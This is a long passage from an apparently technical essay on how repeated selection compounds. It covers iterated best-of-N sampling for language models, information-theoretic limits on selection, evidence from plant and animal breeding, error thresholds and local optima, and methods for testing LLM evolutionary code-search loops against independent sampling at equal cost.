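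The researchers compared one-round and iterated best-of-N on a task in which a model summarizes texts and a reward model scores the summaries. The one-round versions, with N = 4, 8 and 16, stopped improving early in training, and the smaller the N, the sooner they stopped. The iterated versions, which used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and updated the source model every 1,000 training steps, kept improving. When the researchers plotted the logarithm of the reward quantile against KL divergence from the starting model, the two approaches followed essentially the same curve.

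The identity predicts this, since ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Iteration therefore raises the proxy score no more per nat than a one-shot sample would. But it doesn't stall as a fixed N does, which removes one limit on how far the proxy score can rise. A loop of best-of-2 passes 2 nats in its fifth round and adds about 0.7 nats in each round after that. The plot used the reward model's own scores, so it doesn't show whether the true objective also follows one curve.

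In later experiments on Google's Gemma models, KL increased linearly with a version of the method based on best-of-2. This version also reached higher reward at a given KL than reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty settings.

### Where the repetition ends

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that iterated best-of-n converges, and they described its limit as the solution of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. A player's payoff is the average logarithm of the chance that its answer scores at least as well as one from the opponent, minus β times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference model. When both players use the limiting policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching to another policy.

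With plain repetition, β is zero, so the limit puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers the reference model can produce, however rarely it produces them. Nothing in the procedure stops the loop before that point, even if those answers are exploits.

Yang and colleagues also analyze a version that restrains selection by blending the winners' distribution with the current policy and the original reference model after each round. This version converges to an equilibrium with β above zero. They show that, for small β, this equilibrium is close to that of a simpler game based on plain win rates, for which they designed a faster training algorithm.

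How well the brake holds depends on β, and for scores without ties a short calculation shows how. If the opponent plays best-of-k, the best reply has a density proportional to u^(k/β). That reply is itself best-of-k only if k − 1 = k/β, which gives

k = β/(β − 1).

The loop settles at best-of-2 when β = 2 and at best-of-11 when β = 1.1. At β = 1 or below, no k satisfies the equation, so blending in that little of the reference model only slows the loop. The effective k grows each round until the loop reaches the top of the ranking, where individual answers are no longer rare and the calculation breaks down.

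### A ceiling for loops that copy their survivors

In most program evolution, the model stays the same and each survivor's children spread out again, so the best-of-N^M identity no longer applies. A natural control for such a loop is an unselected lineage, in which each round's survivor is a child picked at random.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, used the chain rule for KL divergence to derive a limit on how fast natural selection can shape a population. The same argument gives an upper limit for a loop that keeps the best of n children per round for T rounds. The version below is original arithmetic, not a published result.

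1. Fix a parent. The best of its n children differs from a randomly picked child by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, the single-round formula.
2. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the whole selected lineage and the whole unselected lineage is the sum, over rounds, of the average of those single-round divergences. It is therefore at most T(ln n − (n − 1)/n).
3. The final output is one part of the lineage, and looking at only a part can't increase a KL divergence, so the same ceiling applies to the final output.

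The ceiling is 181 nats for 50 rounds of 100 children, compared with 7.5 nats for one round of 5,000. The 50 rounds can make a given final output up to 100^50 = 10^100 times as likely as it is in the unselected lineage, while the single round can make it at most 5,000 times as likely.

The sum of per-round divergences fell short for the refitted source because refitting changes how the loop produces candidates. The chain rule requires the selected and unselected runs to produce children from a given parent in the same way and differ only in which child they keep.

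The table shows the ceiling for several ways of using 5,000 candidates. The last column is for an example in which each child's score is its parent's score plus a normally distributed random change. The column shows how far the loop's average final score exceeds the unselected lineage's average, in standard deviations of the unselected lineage's final scores.

| Rounds T | Children per round n | Ceiling on KL, in nats | Height above the unselected average, in standard deviations |
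|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 500 | 52 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 181 | 17.7 |
| 500 | 10 | 701 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 809 | 36.8 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 483 | 28.2 |

Both columns peak at about five children per round. In the example with 50 rounds, the KL divergence is about 158 nats, or 87% of the ceiling, so a loop can come close to it. But the example assumes that improvements never run out and that good and bad changes of the same size are equally common, and few real searches meet these conditions.

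The ceiling is also consistent with a known case. Producing the weasel phrase reliably takes about 92 nats of selection relative to random typing, so a loop that keeps one of 100 copies per round needs at least 26 rounds.

Hledík and colleagues explain why selection often achieves much less than such a ceiling allows. The ceiling counts selection's influence on the route a lineage takes as well as on where it ends up, and selection can change the route without changing the endpoint. Selection also has to maintain earlier gains. A loop that reaches the best available score in round 20 of 50 may spend the remaining rounds discarding damaged copies. The ceiling keeps rising during those rounds, but the output doesn't improve.

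Three conditions limit where the figure applies:

- **The children are independent draws, given their parent.** If a model writes its 100 children in one response and makes them deliberately different, the per-round term can rise as high as ln n, and the ceiling for 50 rounds becomes 230 nats.
- **Each round keeps one survivor, and each child has one parent.** A system that keeps a database of programs and combines several of them in a prompt needs a separate calculation.
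- **Selection is the only channel from the evaluator to the next round.** Many language-model loops also put scores or error messages in the prompt, and the ceiling doesn't count the information these carry.

When the prompt includes error messages as feedback, the unselected control lineage can be run with or without them. If the control gets the same messages, the ceiling still holds, but the measure leaves out the messages' effect on the control, which they have already pushed toward high scores. If the control gets no messages, the measure includes the whole effect, but the ceiling fails because the two runs no longer produce children in the same way.

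Arthur's 23-letter version of the weasel shows how much feedback can add. Specifying its target takes 108 bits, and a search that locks each correct letter, in any order, finds it in about 96 tries. That is more than one bit per try. A search that gets feedback only on whether each try was better than the last can gain at most one bit per try, but the locking search also gets feedback on which letters are right.

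### Counting what comparisons can reveal

Computer scientists have derived a similar limit. In *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, Teytaud and Gelly (2006) considered any search that learns about its candidates only by comparing their scores. After c comparisons, such a search can have at most 2^c different histories. If the best answer could be in any of V distinguishable places, the search needs at least log₂ V comparisons to find it with certainty, and slightly fewer if it may sometimes fail. This bound holds however the search mutates its candidates, because the argument assumes nothing about how new ones are made.

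When a search works in rounds, the limit depends on the number of possible outcomes per round. Keeping the best of 100 children has 100 possible outcomes, so each round contributes at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Fifty such rounds contribute at most 332 bits (230 nats), which is the looser of the two ceilings above.

Adding children to a round therefore helps only logarithmically. Going from 100 children to 10,000 takes 100 times as many evaluations per round and, at best, halves the number of rounds.

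Keeping one winner also discards most of the information from the comparisons. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the top 50 of 100 children, so a round that keeps half of them can yield up to 96 bits. A full ranking can yield 525 bits. Teytaud and Gelly show that searches that use the full ranking can do better than searches that only select, at least on some problems, though their most extreme result uses an artificial problem that they say has no practical interest. Still, judging by these counts, a loop with many survivors could apply much more pressure per round than one with a single lineage.

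These limits don't cover searches that use the scores themselves, which can in principle carry any number of bits. One example is a search in which a language model reads "187 of 200 correct, failures on the digit 7" in its prompt.

### Speed limits in biology

Biologists have argued for decades about how much information selection can add per generation. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a 1995 result that if mating pairs have N offspring on average, the information expressed in a species' observable traits can't grow, over the long run, by more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Going from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue eyes is one bit. In a population of constant size, two of each pair's N offspring replace their parents, so selection can keep at most one in N/2, and the limit is the biological counterpart of log₂ n per round. With eight offspring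 per pair, it is two bits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, puts the limit for mammals at one bit, with most of the selection going into repairing copying errors.

Worden accepts that the 1995 proof was not rigorous, and says the limit can fail in the short run. If a mole species still had the genes for eyes, but switched off, a few generations might bring back the whole organ. Similarly, if a language model has already learned a good algorithm, one lucky edit may reproduce all of it, so a small amount of selection produces a very large change in the program.

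The physicist David MacKay disputed the limit in 1999. In his model, fitness is the number of good bits in a genome of G bits, the population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, but when parents' genomes recombine, it can gain about √G bits, or 10,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits.

Worden objects that counting good bits does not measure information. This has some force at first, since the first generation of selection in MacKay's model shifts a random genome by only about half a bit of KL divergence. But that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of generations, so within a few generations the gain exceeds one bit per generation on that measure too. Worden's stronger objection is that MacKay assumes good bits simply add up, while the parts of an eye or an enzyme chain have to work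 together. As with the weasel program, the fast rate depends on partial credit for every small improvement.

Hledík and colleagues help explain why the two sides could reach such different figures. In their analysis, the information a population gains in a generation is at most its size times a measure of how unequally its members reproduce, doubled when every offspring has two selected parents. For each unit of that measure, very strong selection, in which one type takes over at once, yields only about one bit, while weak selection can yield up to one bit per member of the population. Earlier, tighter limits, including Worden's, came from models that left out chance, and so described very strong selection. The more general bound still restricts MacKay's model, where a gain of 10,000 bits per generation requires a population of at least 5,000 when half the offspring survive.

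A loop that keeps a single survivor is the least efficient kind. A loop that keeps a large database and recombines its entries may be more efficient, in which case a limit on how fast a single lineage can improve would understate what the loop can do.

### Other measures of what selection has done

Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that collects results from population genetics, gives the total fitness a population loses as a type spreads from frequency p₀ to the whole population. The total is −ln p₀ nats whether selection is strong or weak, because under strong selection the population loses more fitness per generation but the type takes over sooner. For a type that starts at one in a million, the total is 13.8 nats, which is also the most that six refitted rounds of best-of-10 can supply.

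The post also treats drift, the random variation in which individuals reproduce, as noise in a channel. Under a simplified model, at most ½ ln(1 + N × V) nats of information get through per generation, where N is the effective population size and V is the variance of log fitness. A noisy evaluator plays a similar role in an engineered loop, because a candidate with a lucky score can displace a better one.

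Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, uses a symmetric measure of the change selection causes. If selection changes the frequency of each type in proportion to its fitness, average log fitness rises by the KL divergence of the new population from the old plus the divergence of the old from the new. This sum is called the Jeffreys divergence, and Sessa and colleagues train their models with a weighted version of it. It can differ greatly from ordinary KL. For best-of-10, the ordinary KL divergence is 1.4 nats and the Jeffreys divergence is 8.1, because the Jeffreys divergence gives great weight to the near-disappearance of poor candidates. A figure for optimization pressure therefore means little without the name and direction of the divergence.

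Counting how much of a finished design looks optimized, instead of computing a divergence, can greatly overestimate the information that selection created. Peck and Waxman (2025) show this in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* with a common estimate that assigns two bits to each site in a genome where any change would be harmful. They apply it to a standard model in which every site affects the fitness contribution of every other. Starting from a random genome of 5 million sites, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, because no single change can then increase fitness. Every site now meets the estimate's criterion, so the estimate is 10 million bits, although nearly all of the genome is still random.

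Most lines of an evolved program can come straight from the model's first draft even when changing any one of them breaks something, so it is easy to make the same mistake and credit selection with every line. Peck and Waxman propose measuring "reproductive information" instead, which is the reduction in an observer's uncertainty about which organisms exist when the observer applies the theory of natural selection to the known fitness of each type. Like KL from the unselected lineage, this measures the difference that selection makes, however intricate the result looks.

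### Estimating the pressure a loop has applied

The ceiling depends only on n and T, so it is the same whether a loop makes great progress or stalls in its second round. To measure how much pressure a loop applied, an engineer has to compare its results with a control.

1. Run the unselected lineage. Use the same starting point, prompts, model settings and number of rounds, but pick each survivor at random. When the children are independent, a random child is simply one child, so the control needs only one candidate per round. For a loop of 50 rounds of 100, the original budget of 5,000 candidates pays for 100 control lineages. If the loop picks parents from a database by score, the control picks them at random.
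2. Score the last program in each control lineage with the same evaluator. Taking the best program each lineage ever produced would bring selection back in.
3. Find the fraction p of control scores that are at least as high as the loop's final score. The bits of selection are log₂(1/p). Repeat the loop several times if possible, because a single run may be lucky.
4. Draw a sample of single candidates from the reference distribution, with no loop at all, and estimate the probability q that one of them matches the loop's score. A one-shot sample needs about 0.69/q draws for an even chance of a match.

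Suppose the post office's loop ends with a program that reads 184 of the 200 test images correctly. The 100 control lineages average 130 with a standard deviation of 15, and none reaches 184. From that count alone, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%, so selection supplied at least 5 bits. If the control scores follow a normal curve, 184 is 3.6 standard deviations above their mean, p is about 1 in 6,300, and the estimate of selection's contribution rises to 12.6 bits. Programs written in a single attempt average 120 with a standard deviation of 16, so 184 is four standard deviations above their mean and q is about 1 in 32,000. The loop's 5,000 candidates were therefore equivalent to about 22,000 one-shot draws.

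Both larger figures depend on the shape of the upper tail, which nobody has observed. Scores on a test with a maximum of 200 may have a thinner upper tail than a normal curve, but an exploit could make the tail much fatter. The engineer should report the counted limit next to the extrapolated figure.

An engineer needs both the control lineage and the one-shot sample because they measure different things. A language model that keeps rewriting a program without selection tends to return to earlier structures. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked a model to alter small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on each of three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared in the chain, often by alternating between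 two versions. Traditional random edits, which replace part of a program with newly generated code, did not cause comparable narrowing.

A control lineage can therefore end up worse than a single fresh draw, or better if the model's tendencies suit the task. When it ends up worse, comparing the loop only with the control makes the loop look better than it is. Narrowing also produces many tied control scores, so a small number of controls gives little information about the tail.

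If the loop shows scores or error messages to the model, a second control is worth running. Both control lineages choose survivors at random, but only the first shows the model this feedback. Any difference between the two controls comes from the feedback, and the remaining gap between the first control and the full loop comes from selection.

Scores also capture only part of the change that selection makes. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information visible in a trait can't exceed the information in the genes behind it. For software, this means the KL divergence between the score distributions of many loop runs and many control runs is a lower bound on the divergence between the distributions of the programs themselves, so two loops with the same scores may have changed their programs by very different amounts.

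## What lets gains accumulate and what stops them

A loop of 50 rounds with 100 children each can apply up to 181 nats of selection to its output, but many loops stall long before that. Plant and animal breeders have predicted and measured progress from repeated selection for about a century, and their basic formula gives the gain from one round.

### The breeder's equation

The formula is

response = i × h² × σ

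The response to selection is how far the offspring's average exceeds that of their parents' generation. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen parents average above their generation. The phenotypic standard deviation, σ, is the spread of the trait as measured. The heritability, h², is the share of the chosen parents' lead that their offspring inherit. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines heritability as the variance that parents pass on reliably (the additive genetic variance) divided by the total variance. The same trait can have different heritabilities in different populations and environments.

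Suppose a breeder keeps the top 10% of a normally distributed population and the heritability is 0.5. The top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the offspring gain 1.755 × 0.5, or about 0.88 standard deviations. If the breeder instead picks the best of 1,000 once, that individual averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the next generation gains about 1.6. With 100 candidates per round, repeated selection roughly matches the single choice after two rounds and passes it in the third.

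Ten rounds would gain 8.8 standard deviations if every round matched the first, but later rounds usually gain less. Parents chosen from the top of a ranking resemble one another, so their families differ less than families did before. Hill describes an idealized model from the statistician R. A. Fisher in which infinitely many genes each have a tiny effect, and the shuffling of genes within each family keeps supplying new differences. In that model, with this example's figures, the gain per round drops from 0.88 to 0.73 in the second round and then settles near 0.70. Ten rounds yield about 7.2 standard deviations, still more than four times what the same 1,000 candidates yield in one round.

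Breeders also write the response as selection intensity × accuracy × the standard deviation of the heritable part. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour* uses this form for laying hens. Accuracy is the correlation between the selection criterion and what the offspring inherit. For any given number of candidates screened, halving the accuracy halves the gain per round.

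An engineer can measure realized heritability in software, which has no genes, by dividing the gain in the next round's average by the winners' lead over the current average. Suppose 100 programs that classify images for the post office average 150 correct, the winner gets 175, and the winner's 100 children average 160. The children kept 10 of the winner's 25-image lead, so the realized heritability is 10/25, or 0.4. They lost the other 15 to edits that broke something.

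### A century of maize

The longest well-known record of artificial selection comes from the University of Illinois. In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began breeding four strains from one variety of maize, one strain each for kernels with high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that the breeders kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment, most recently 12 out of 60. By 2005 the high-oil strain had reached 106 generations.

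Smith (1908), in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*, reported that ten generations of selection in corn raised average oil from 4.70% to 7.37% and average protein from 10.92% to 14.26%. By generation 100, the high-oil strain had reached 22.4% oil.

Dudley's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.41 percentage points of oil among the original ears, so the high-oil strain rose by roughly 43 of those standard deviations. One hundred generations of 60 ears is 6,000 ears. If all of them had come from the original variety, the one with the most oil would have had about 6.2%, and at a heritability of 0.5 its offspring would have averaged about 5.5%.

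In the high-oil strain, the average gain per generation fell from 0.22 points in the first nine generations to 0.16 in generations 59 to 100, while realized heritability fell from 0.50 to 0.08. The gain fell proportionally less than heritability because the spread among ears grew as the average rose, so the selected ears exceeded their generation's average by more. Dividing gain by heritability puts their lead at about 0.4 points early on and about 2 points later. Steady progress is therefore possible with low heritability if the candidates still differ enough.

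Progress in the low-oil and low-protein strains stopped by generation 76. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the limit for low oil to measurement and the limit for low protein to the plant's physiology. Once the kernels contain almost no oil, the assay can't measure which ears have less. Similarly, an evaluator with a maximum of 200 points can't measure improvement beyond that score.

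Limits predicted from the progress so far would have been too low. At generation 76, Dudley estimated that 54 effective genetic factors separated the two oil strains. By generation 90 the high-oil strain had moved further, and the estimate rose to 69. The estimate for protein rose from 122 to 173. The high strains had not reached a limit when Dudley wrote, though by its 116th cycle the high-protein strain no longer seemed to be responding.

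### Embryo selection on paper

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compared one round of embryo selection with several, assuming that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
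| Five generations of best of 10 | under 65 |
| Ten generations of best of 10 | under 130 |

The one-round figures are 7.5 times the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they come from a simulation of 10 million couples. For multiple generations, Shulman and Bostrom give only upper limits, with a warning about diminishing returns. The limits are loose, since five gains of 11.5 add up to only 57.5. Nobody has observed people near the top of that range, so the figures there extrapolate an additive model far outside its data.

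Selection could be repeated within a few years if laboratories turned cells from the selected embryos into sperm and eggs, crossed them to produce new embryos, and selected again, but this technology was then only a proposal. In the abstract published with the MIRI preprint, Shulman and Bostrom write that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, though large effects could accumulate over generations. They also warn about inbreeding, which the repeated procedure could avoid only by starting with many donors or using some of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes.

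The table also takes the prediction as given. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long online analysis, estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points for the best of 10 embryos with the best genetic predictor of 2016, and about 9 with the best that common genetic variants could support. It adds that repeated selection can't use variants that none of the original donors carried, and that a breeder who selects very hard in each generation loses useful variants by accident.

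### Using up the variation

Selection can keep raising scores for a long time by recombining existing variation. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each present in half the candidates and each adding one point. Scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a candidate with all 100 features is 10 standard deviations above the mean. Only one candidate in 2^100 has them all, so drawing one at random is practically impossible, but a population that keeps mixing its best members can produce one without any new features. With L such features, the maximum score is √L standard deviations above the mean, or 100 standard deviations for a trait with 10,000 features.

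Once selection has used up the existing variation, gains stop unless new variation appears. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a clear example of gains halting in fruit flies. The researchers bred flies for resistance or sensitivity to alcohol and kept unselected control lines. By generation 25, alcohol overcame the control lines after an average of 7.4 and 8.8 minutes, the sensitive lines after 2.9 and 2.7, and the resistant lines after 17.6 and 19.3. Ten more generations of selection produced almost no change.

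Gains can stop before variation runs out. After 48 generations of the maize experiment, the breeders reversed the direction of selection in each strain. Three of the four strains appeared to respond within two cycles, and the low-oil strain responded later, so useful differences still remained.

A trait can also stop improving because further gains would harm other traits. As the high-oil strain went from 16.1% to 22.4% oil between generations 65 and 100, starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. A kernel has limited room, and a breeder who also needed starch would have stopped selecting for oil sooner. The same problem arises when a program must become more accurate while staying fast.

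New mutations can sustain a population's response to selection. According to *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, flour beetles gained weight through 130 generations of selection with only a small decline in genetic variance, and new mutations explained this best. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even genetically uniform populations respond to selection after an initial delay. A language model that writes new code each round also supplies new variation, unless it keeps returning to the same few structures, as the model in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment did.

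### Small populations

A breeding population loses variation by chance as well as by selection, because some useful genes fail to reach the next generation. Geneticists describe the speed of this loss with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealized population that loses variation at the same rate. Chance removes 1/(2Ne) of the heritable variance in each generation.

The geneticist Alan Robertson drew a limit from this in 1960. If R₁ is the response in the first generation and nothing renews the variation, the responses shrink by the same factor each time, and their total is

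R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + (1 − 1/(2Ne))² + …] = 2Ne × R₁.

About half of this total arrives in the first 1.4Ne generations. The derivation assumes that many genes each have a small effect and that the spread in the measured trait stays roughly constant.

Robertson's limit creates a trade-off, because keeping fewer survivors raises the selection intensity but lowers Ne. The table gives gains in standard deviations and assumes 100 candidates per generation, an initial heritability of 0.5, survivors that contribute equally, and no new variation.

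| Survivors per generation | First generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 7.0 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 39.9 |

The harshest selection produces the largest gain in the first generation but the lowest limit on total gain. Keeping half the population gives the highest limit, because the limit is proportional to the number of survivors times the selection intensity, and that product is largest when half survive. For a run of only ten generations, keeping 10 of 100 is better than keeping half.

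In practice, Robertson's limit is often far away. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* describes mice bred for longer shin bones with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. Their effective population size was about 46, which puts the limit at about 90 generations' worth of response. At generation 17, the gains were still steady. Gains in other selection experiments on similar mice stalled at around generations 20 to 25, possibly because natural selection opposed further change rather than because variation had run out.

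The high-oil maize strain exceeded Robertson's limit on total gain. Dudley gives an inbreeding coefficient above 0.8 at generation 70, which means that chance had removed more than 80% of the original variation and that Ne was at most about 22. At the early rate of 0.22 points per generation, Robertson's limit would be less than 10 points of oil, but the strain had gained nearly 18.

Mutation explains at least part of the excess. Hill reports that new mutations typically add heritable variance equal to about 0.1% of the environmental variance per generation. If the mutations were otherwise harmless, gain and loss of variance would balance at a heritable variance of 2Ne times that amount. This gives a heritability of one third for Ne = 250 and about 4% for Ne = 22, the same order of magnitude as the 8% in the late maize generations. Hill cautions that real populations don't follow this relationship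 closely, because many mutations are harmful. The derivation also assumes a constant spread, whereas the spread among high-oil ears grew.

Dudley suggests that interactions between genes also contribute, since they could make old variants useful again in a changed genetic background. Hill presents evidence against this. In a cross between the high and low oil strains, about 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, and their effects were essentially additive.

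Recombination, which mixes traits from different parents, also helps gains accumulate. In 1962 the maize breeder E. R. Leng concluded from the first 61 generations of selection that recombination over many generations may be especially effective. Without it, two improvements that arise in different candidates compete, and the loop has to discard one and find it again later. Recombination can put both into one descendant, though *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution* shows that even sexual populations suffer some interference when many improvements spread at once. A program loop with one survivor and one parent per child cannot combine improvements from separate children.

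### Copying errors, and how many rounds they cost

A loop needs some errors in copying, since a perfect copy is never better than its parent. But each error is much more likely to damage a good candidate than to improve it. The final step of the weasel program shows the balance. Suppose 27 of the 28 letters are right, and the loop keeps the parent as a candidate so that it can't lose ground. A copy succeeds if it changes the wrong letter to the right one and leaves the other 27 correct. With an error rate of μ per letter, the chance is

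(μ/27) × (1 − 26μ/27)^27.

The table gives the average wait for success.

| Error rate per letter | Copies needed | Rounds with 10 copies | Rounds with 100 copies | Rounds with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27,700 | 2,770 | 278 | 28 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 351 | 36 | 4.0 |
| 3.7% (1 in 27) | 1,940 | 195 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 4,160 | 416 | 42 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 43,500 | 4,350 | 436 | 44 |

The best mutation rate is about one error per copy. Lower rates waste copies on duplicates of the parent, and higher rates add new errors to most of the copies that fix a wrong letter. Making ten times as many copies per round cuts the number of rounds almost tenfold while successes are rare. It doesn't reduce the total number of copies, and once a round usually contains a success, extra copies are wasted. A large population therefore saves time if the evaluations can run in parallel, but it doesn't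 save computation.

If the loop discards the parent, as Dawkins's did, errors can also undo earlier gains. At a 20% error rate, only about 1 copy in 320 keeps all 27 correct letters, so in a loop with 100 copies, the best copy would have fewer correct letters than its parent in about three rounds out of four.

Longer phrases make this worse. If the phrase were 1,000 letters long, with the weasel program's error rate of 1 in 27 and 100 copies per round, each copy of a finished phrase would contain about 36 errors. Starting from random letters, the loop would improve until it had about 220 letters right, where even the best of 100 copies is usually no better than its parent. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about 38% of the copies of a finished phrase would be perfect, and the loop could keep all its gains.

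As a rough rule, a loop that doesn't save the parent can keep its gains only if the average number of harmful errors per copy is below ln n, where n is the number of copies per round. The limit is 4.6 errors for 100 copies and 9.2 for 10,000. Biologists call a similar limit the error threshold. It also applies to loops that rewrite programs. If a rewrite has a 5% chance of breaking each working feature, a program with 50 features survives intact in about 8% of rewrites, but one with 500 features almost never does, so the obvious remedy is to make smaller edits.

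Many systems also save the best candidate. This protects real gains, but with a noisy evaluator it also protects a candidate that scored well by luck, which can block better ones for many rounds.

### Local optima

A candidate is at a local optimum if no single change improves it, even if much better candidates exist further away. Cumulative selection stops there, even with plenty of variation and accurate copying, because every path to a better candidate begins with a change for the worse. Peck and Waxman's model genome reached a local optimum after about 17 beneficial mutations.

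Escaping requires several changes at once, and each additional change greatly increases the number of tries needed. At the weasel's error rate, a copy makes one specific correction without damaging anything about once in 1,900 tries. Two specific corrections together take about 1.4 million tries, and three take about 960 million. A loop with 5,000 candidates will usually find the single correction but almost never two or three together.

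What counts as a single change depends on who or what makes the edits. In one edit, a language model can rename a variable everywhere it occurs or replace one sorting method with another, which random letter changes would almost never do. A program can therefore be a local optimum for random mutation and still be easy for a model to improve. But models tend to make some kinds of edits more than others, and selection cannot act on a change that the model never proposes, however small.

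Cumulative selection is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum if it keeps several different candidates each round, since one of them may lead to a better solution, or if it occasionally accepts a worse candidate. Both methods slow progress on problems where keeping only the best candidate each round would have worked.

### Two toy landscapes

Two artificial problems are opposite extremes in how well gains accumulate. In each, the answer is a string of L bits, and only one string is completely correct. The loop copies a single parent string with a 1/L chance of flipping each bit, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

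In the problem that computer scientists call OneMax, the score is the number of correct bits. If k bits are wrong, the chance that a copy fixes one of them and changes nothing else is at least k/(eL), where e is about 2.72. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most eL/k. Adding up the waits from k = L down to k = 1 gives

eL × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) ≈ eL × (ln L + 0.58).

The number of evaluations grows on the order of L log L, where L is the number of bits. For 100 bits it is about 1,400, compared with 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, for random guessing.

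In the other problem, known as the needle in a haystack, the complete answer scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Because all wrong strings score the same, the loop can't use scores to decide where to look next. It is a little slower than guessing, because about 37% of its copies are identical to the parent and waste an evaluation. If the loop accepted only strictly better copies, it would do far worse, since it would stay at its starting point and have to reach the answer in a single jump.

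Most real tasks lie between the two, and a small variation shows how quickly the number of tries needed can change. In this version, 100 bits are divided into blocks, and only a completely correct block earns credit. In each try, the loop picks a block at random, replaces it with random bits, and keeps the result unless the score falls. In the table, every block starts out wrong.

| Bits that must be right together | Average number of tries |
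|---|---|
| 1 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 12 million |
| 50 | 3.4 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Randomly guessing the whole string takes 1.3 × 10^30 tries in every row, and the upper limit on information for a given number of tries is also the same. The number of tries the loop needs depends far more on the size of the smallest step that is rewarded than on the length of the answer.

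A programming task with 200 separate test cases might resemble the top rows, and a task with a single pass-or-fail check might resemble the bottom row. But if one missing insight causes all the failures, 200 tests give no more guidance than one. An engineer can only tell which kind of task they have by comparing cumulative selection with one-shot sampling, using equal resources for each.

### Questions to ask before expecting gains to compound

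An engineer can answer most of these from the logs of a short trial run.

- How much of a winner's lead do its children keep? If the realized heritability is near zero, the loop is an expensive form of one-shot sampling.
- Do the children still differ from one another in later rounds? A shrinking spread of scores, or the same few program structures coming back, means that the supply of variation is drying up.
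- What fraction of children score at least as well as their parent? With n children per round, a fraction well below 1/n means that most rounds will lose ground unless the loop saves its best candidate.
- What is the smallest change that the evaluator rewards? If scores sit still for many rounds and then jump, credit comes in large blocks, and a longer run may buy very little.
- How many survivors does each round keep, and can a child inherit from more than one? A single lineage suits a short run. A long one benefits from more survivors and from combining them.
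- How much room does the score have left? A loop at 196 out of 200 can't show much further improvement even if the programs keep getting better.
- What has got worse while the score went up? The maize breeders found out about starch because they measured it.

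## Testing whether a language-model loop beats independent sampling

Logs from a trial run are no substitute for comparing a loop with independent sampling at equal cost, but few researchers make that comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that use search to improve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, and none of the 27 came with an equal-budget random search as a control. The studies that do include a control disagree, partly because they ran the test differently. A sound test has five steps:

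1. Choose the unit of cost.
2. Run independent sampling as a control, with the same evaluator and the same budget.
3. Try several ways of dividing the loop's budget between separate runs and rounds within a run.
4. Repeat the runs, and score the winners again.
5. Remove one ingredient of the loop at a time.

### The unit of cost

Most papers on program evolution compare methods by number of candidates, so a loop that produces 8,000 programs is compared with 8,000 independent samples. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven that comparison is by analyzing 600 logged runs of the language model gpt-5-mini. The runs covered five tasks and three systems, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of task and system. The systems were OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents) and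 AdaEvolve (which adapts its search as it goes).

An independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens, while a candidate from a loop used between 16,000 and 39,000. The ratio averaged 5.7 and ranged from 4.6 to 7.2 across tasks. A loop's prompt contains the program the model is editing and part of the archive of earlier programs, both of which grow during the run, while the prompt for an independent sample needs only the task description. Token use also varied between loops. On one task, the system that used the most tokens per candidate used 1.9 times as many as the system that used the fewest.

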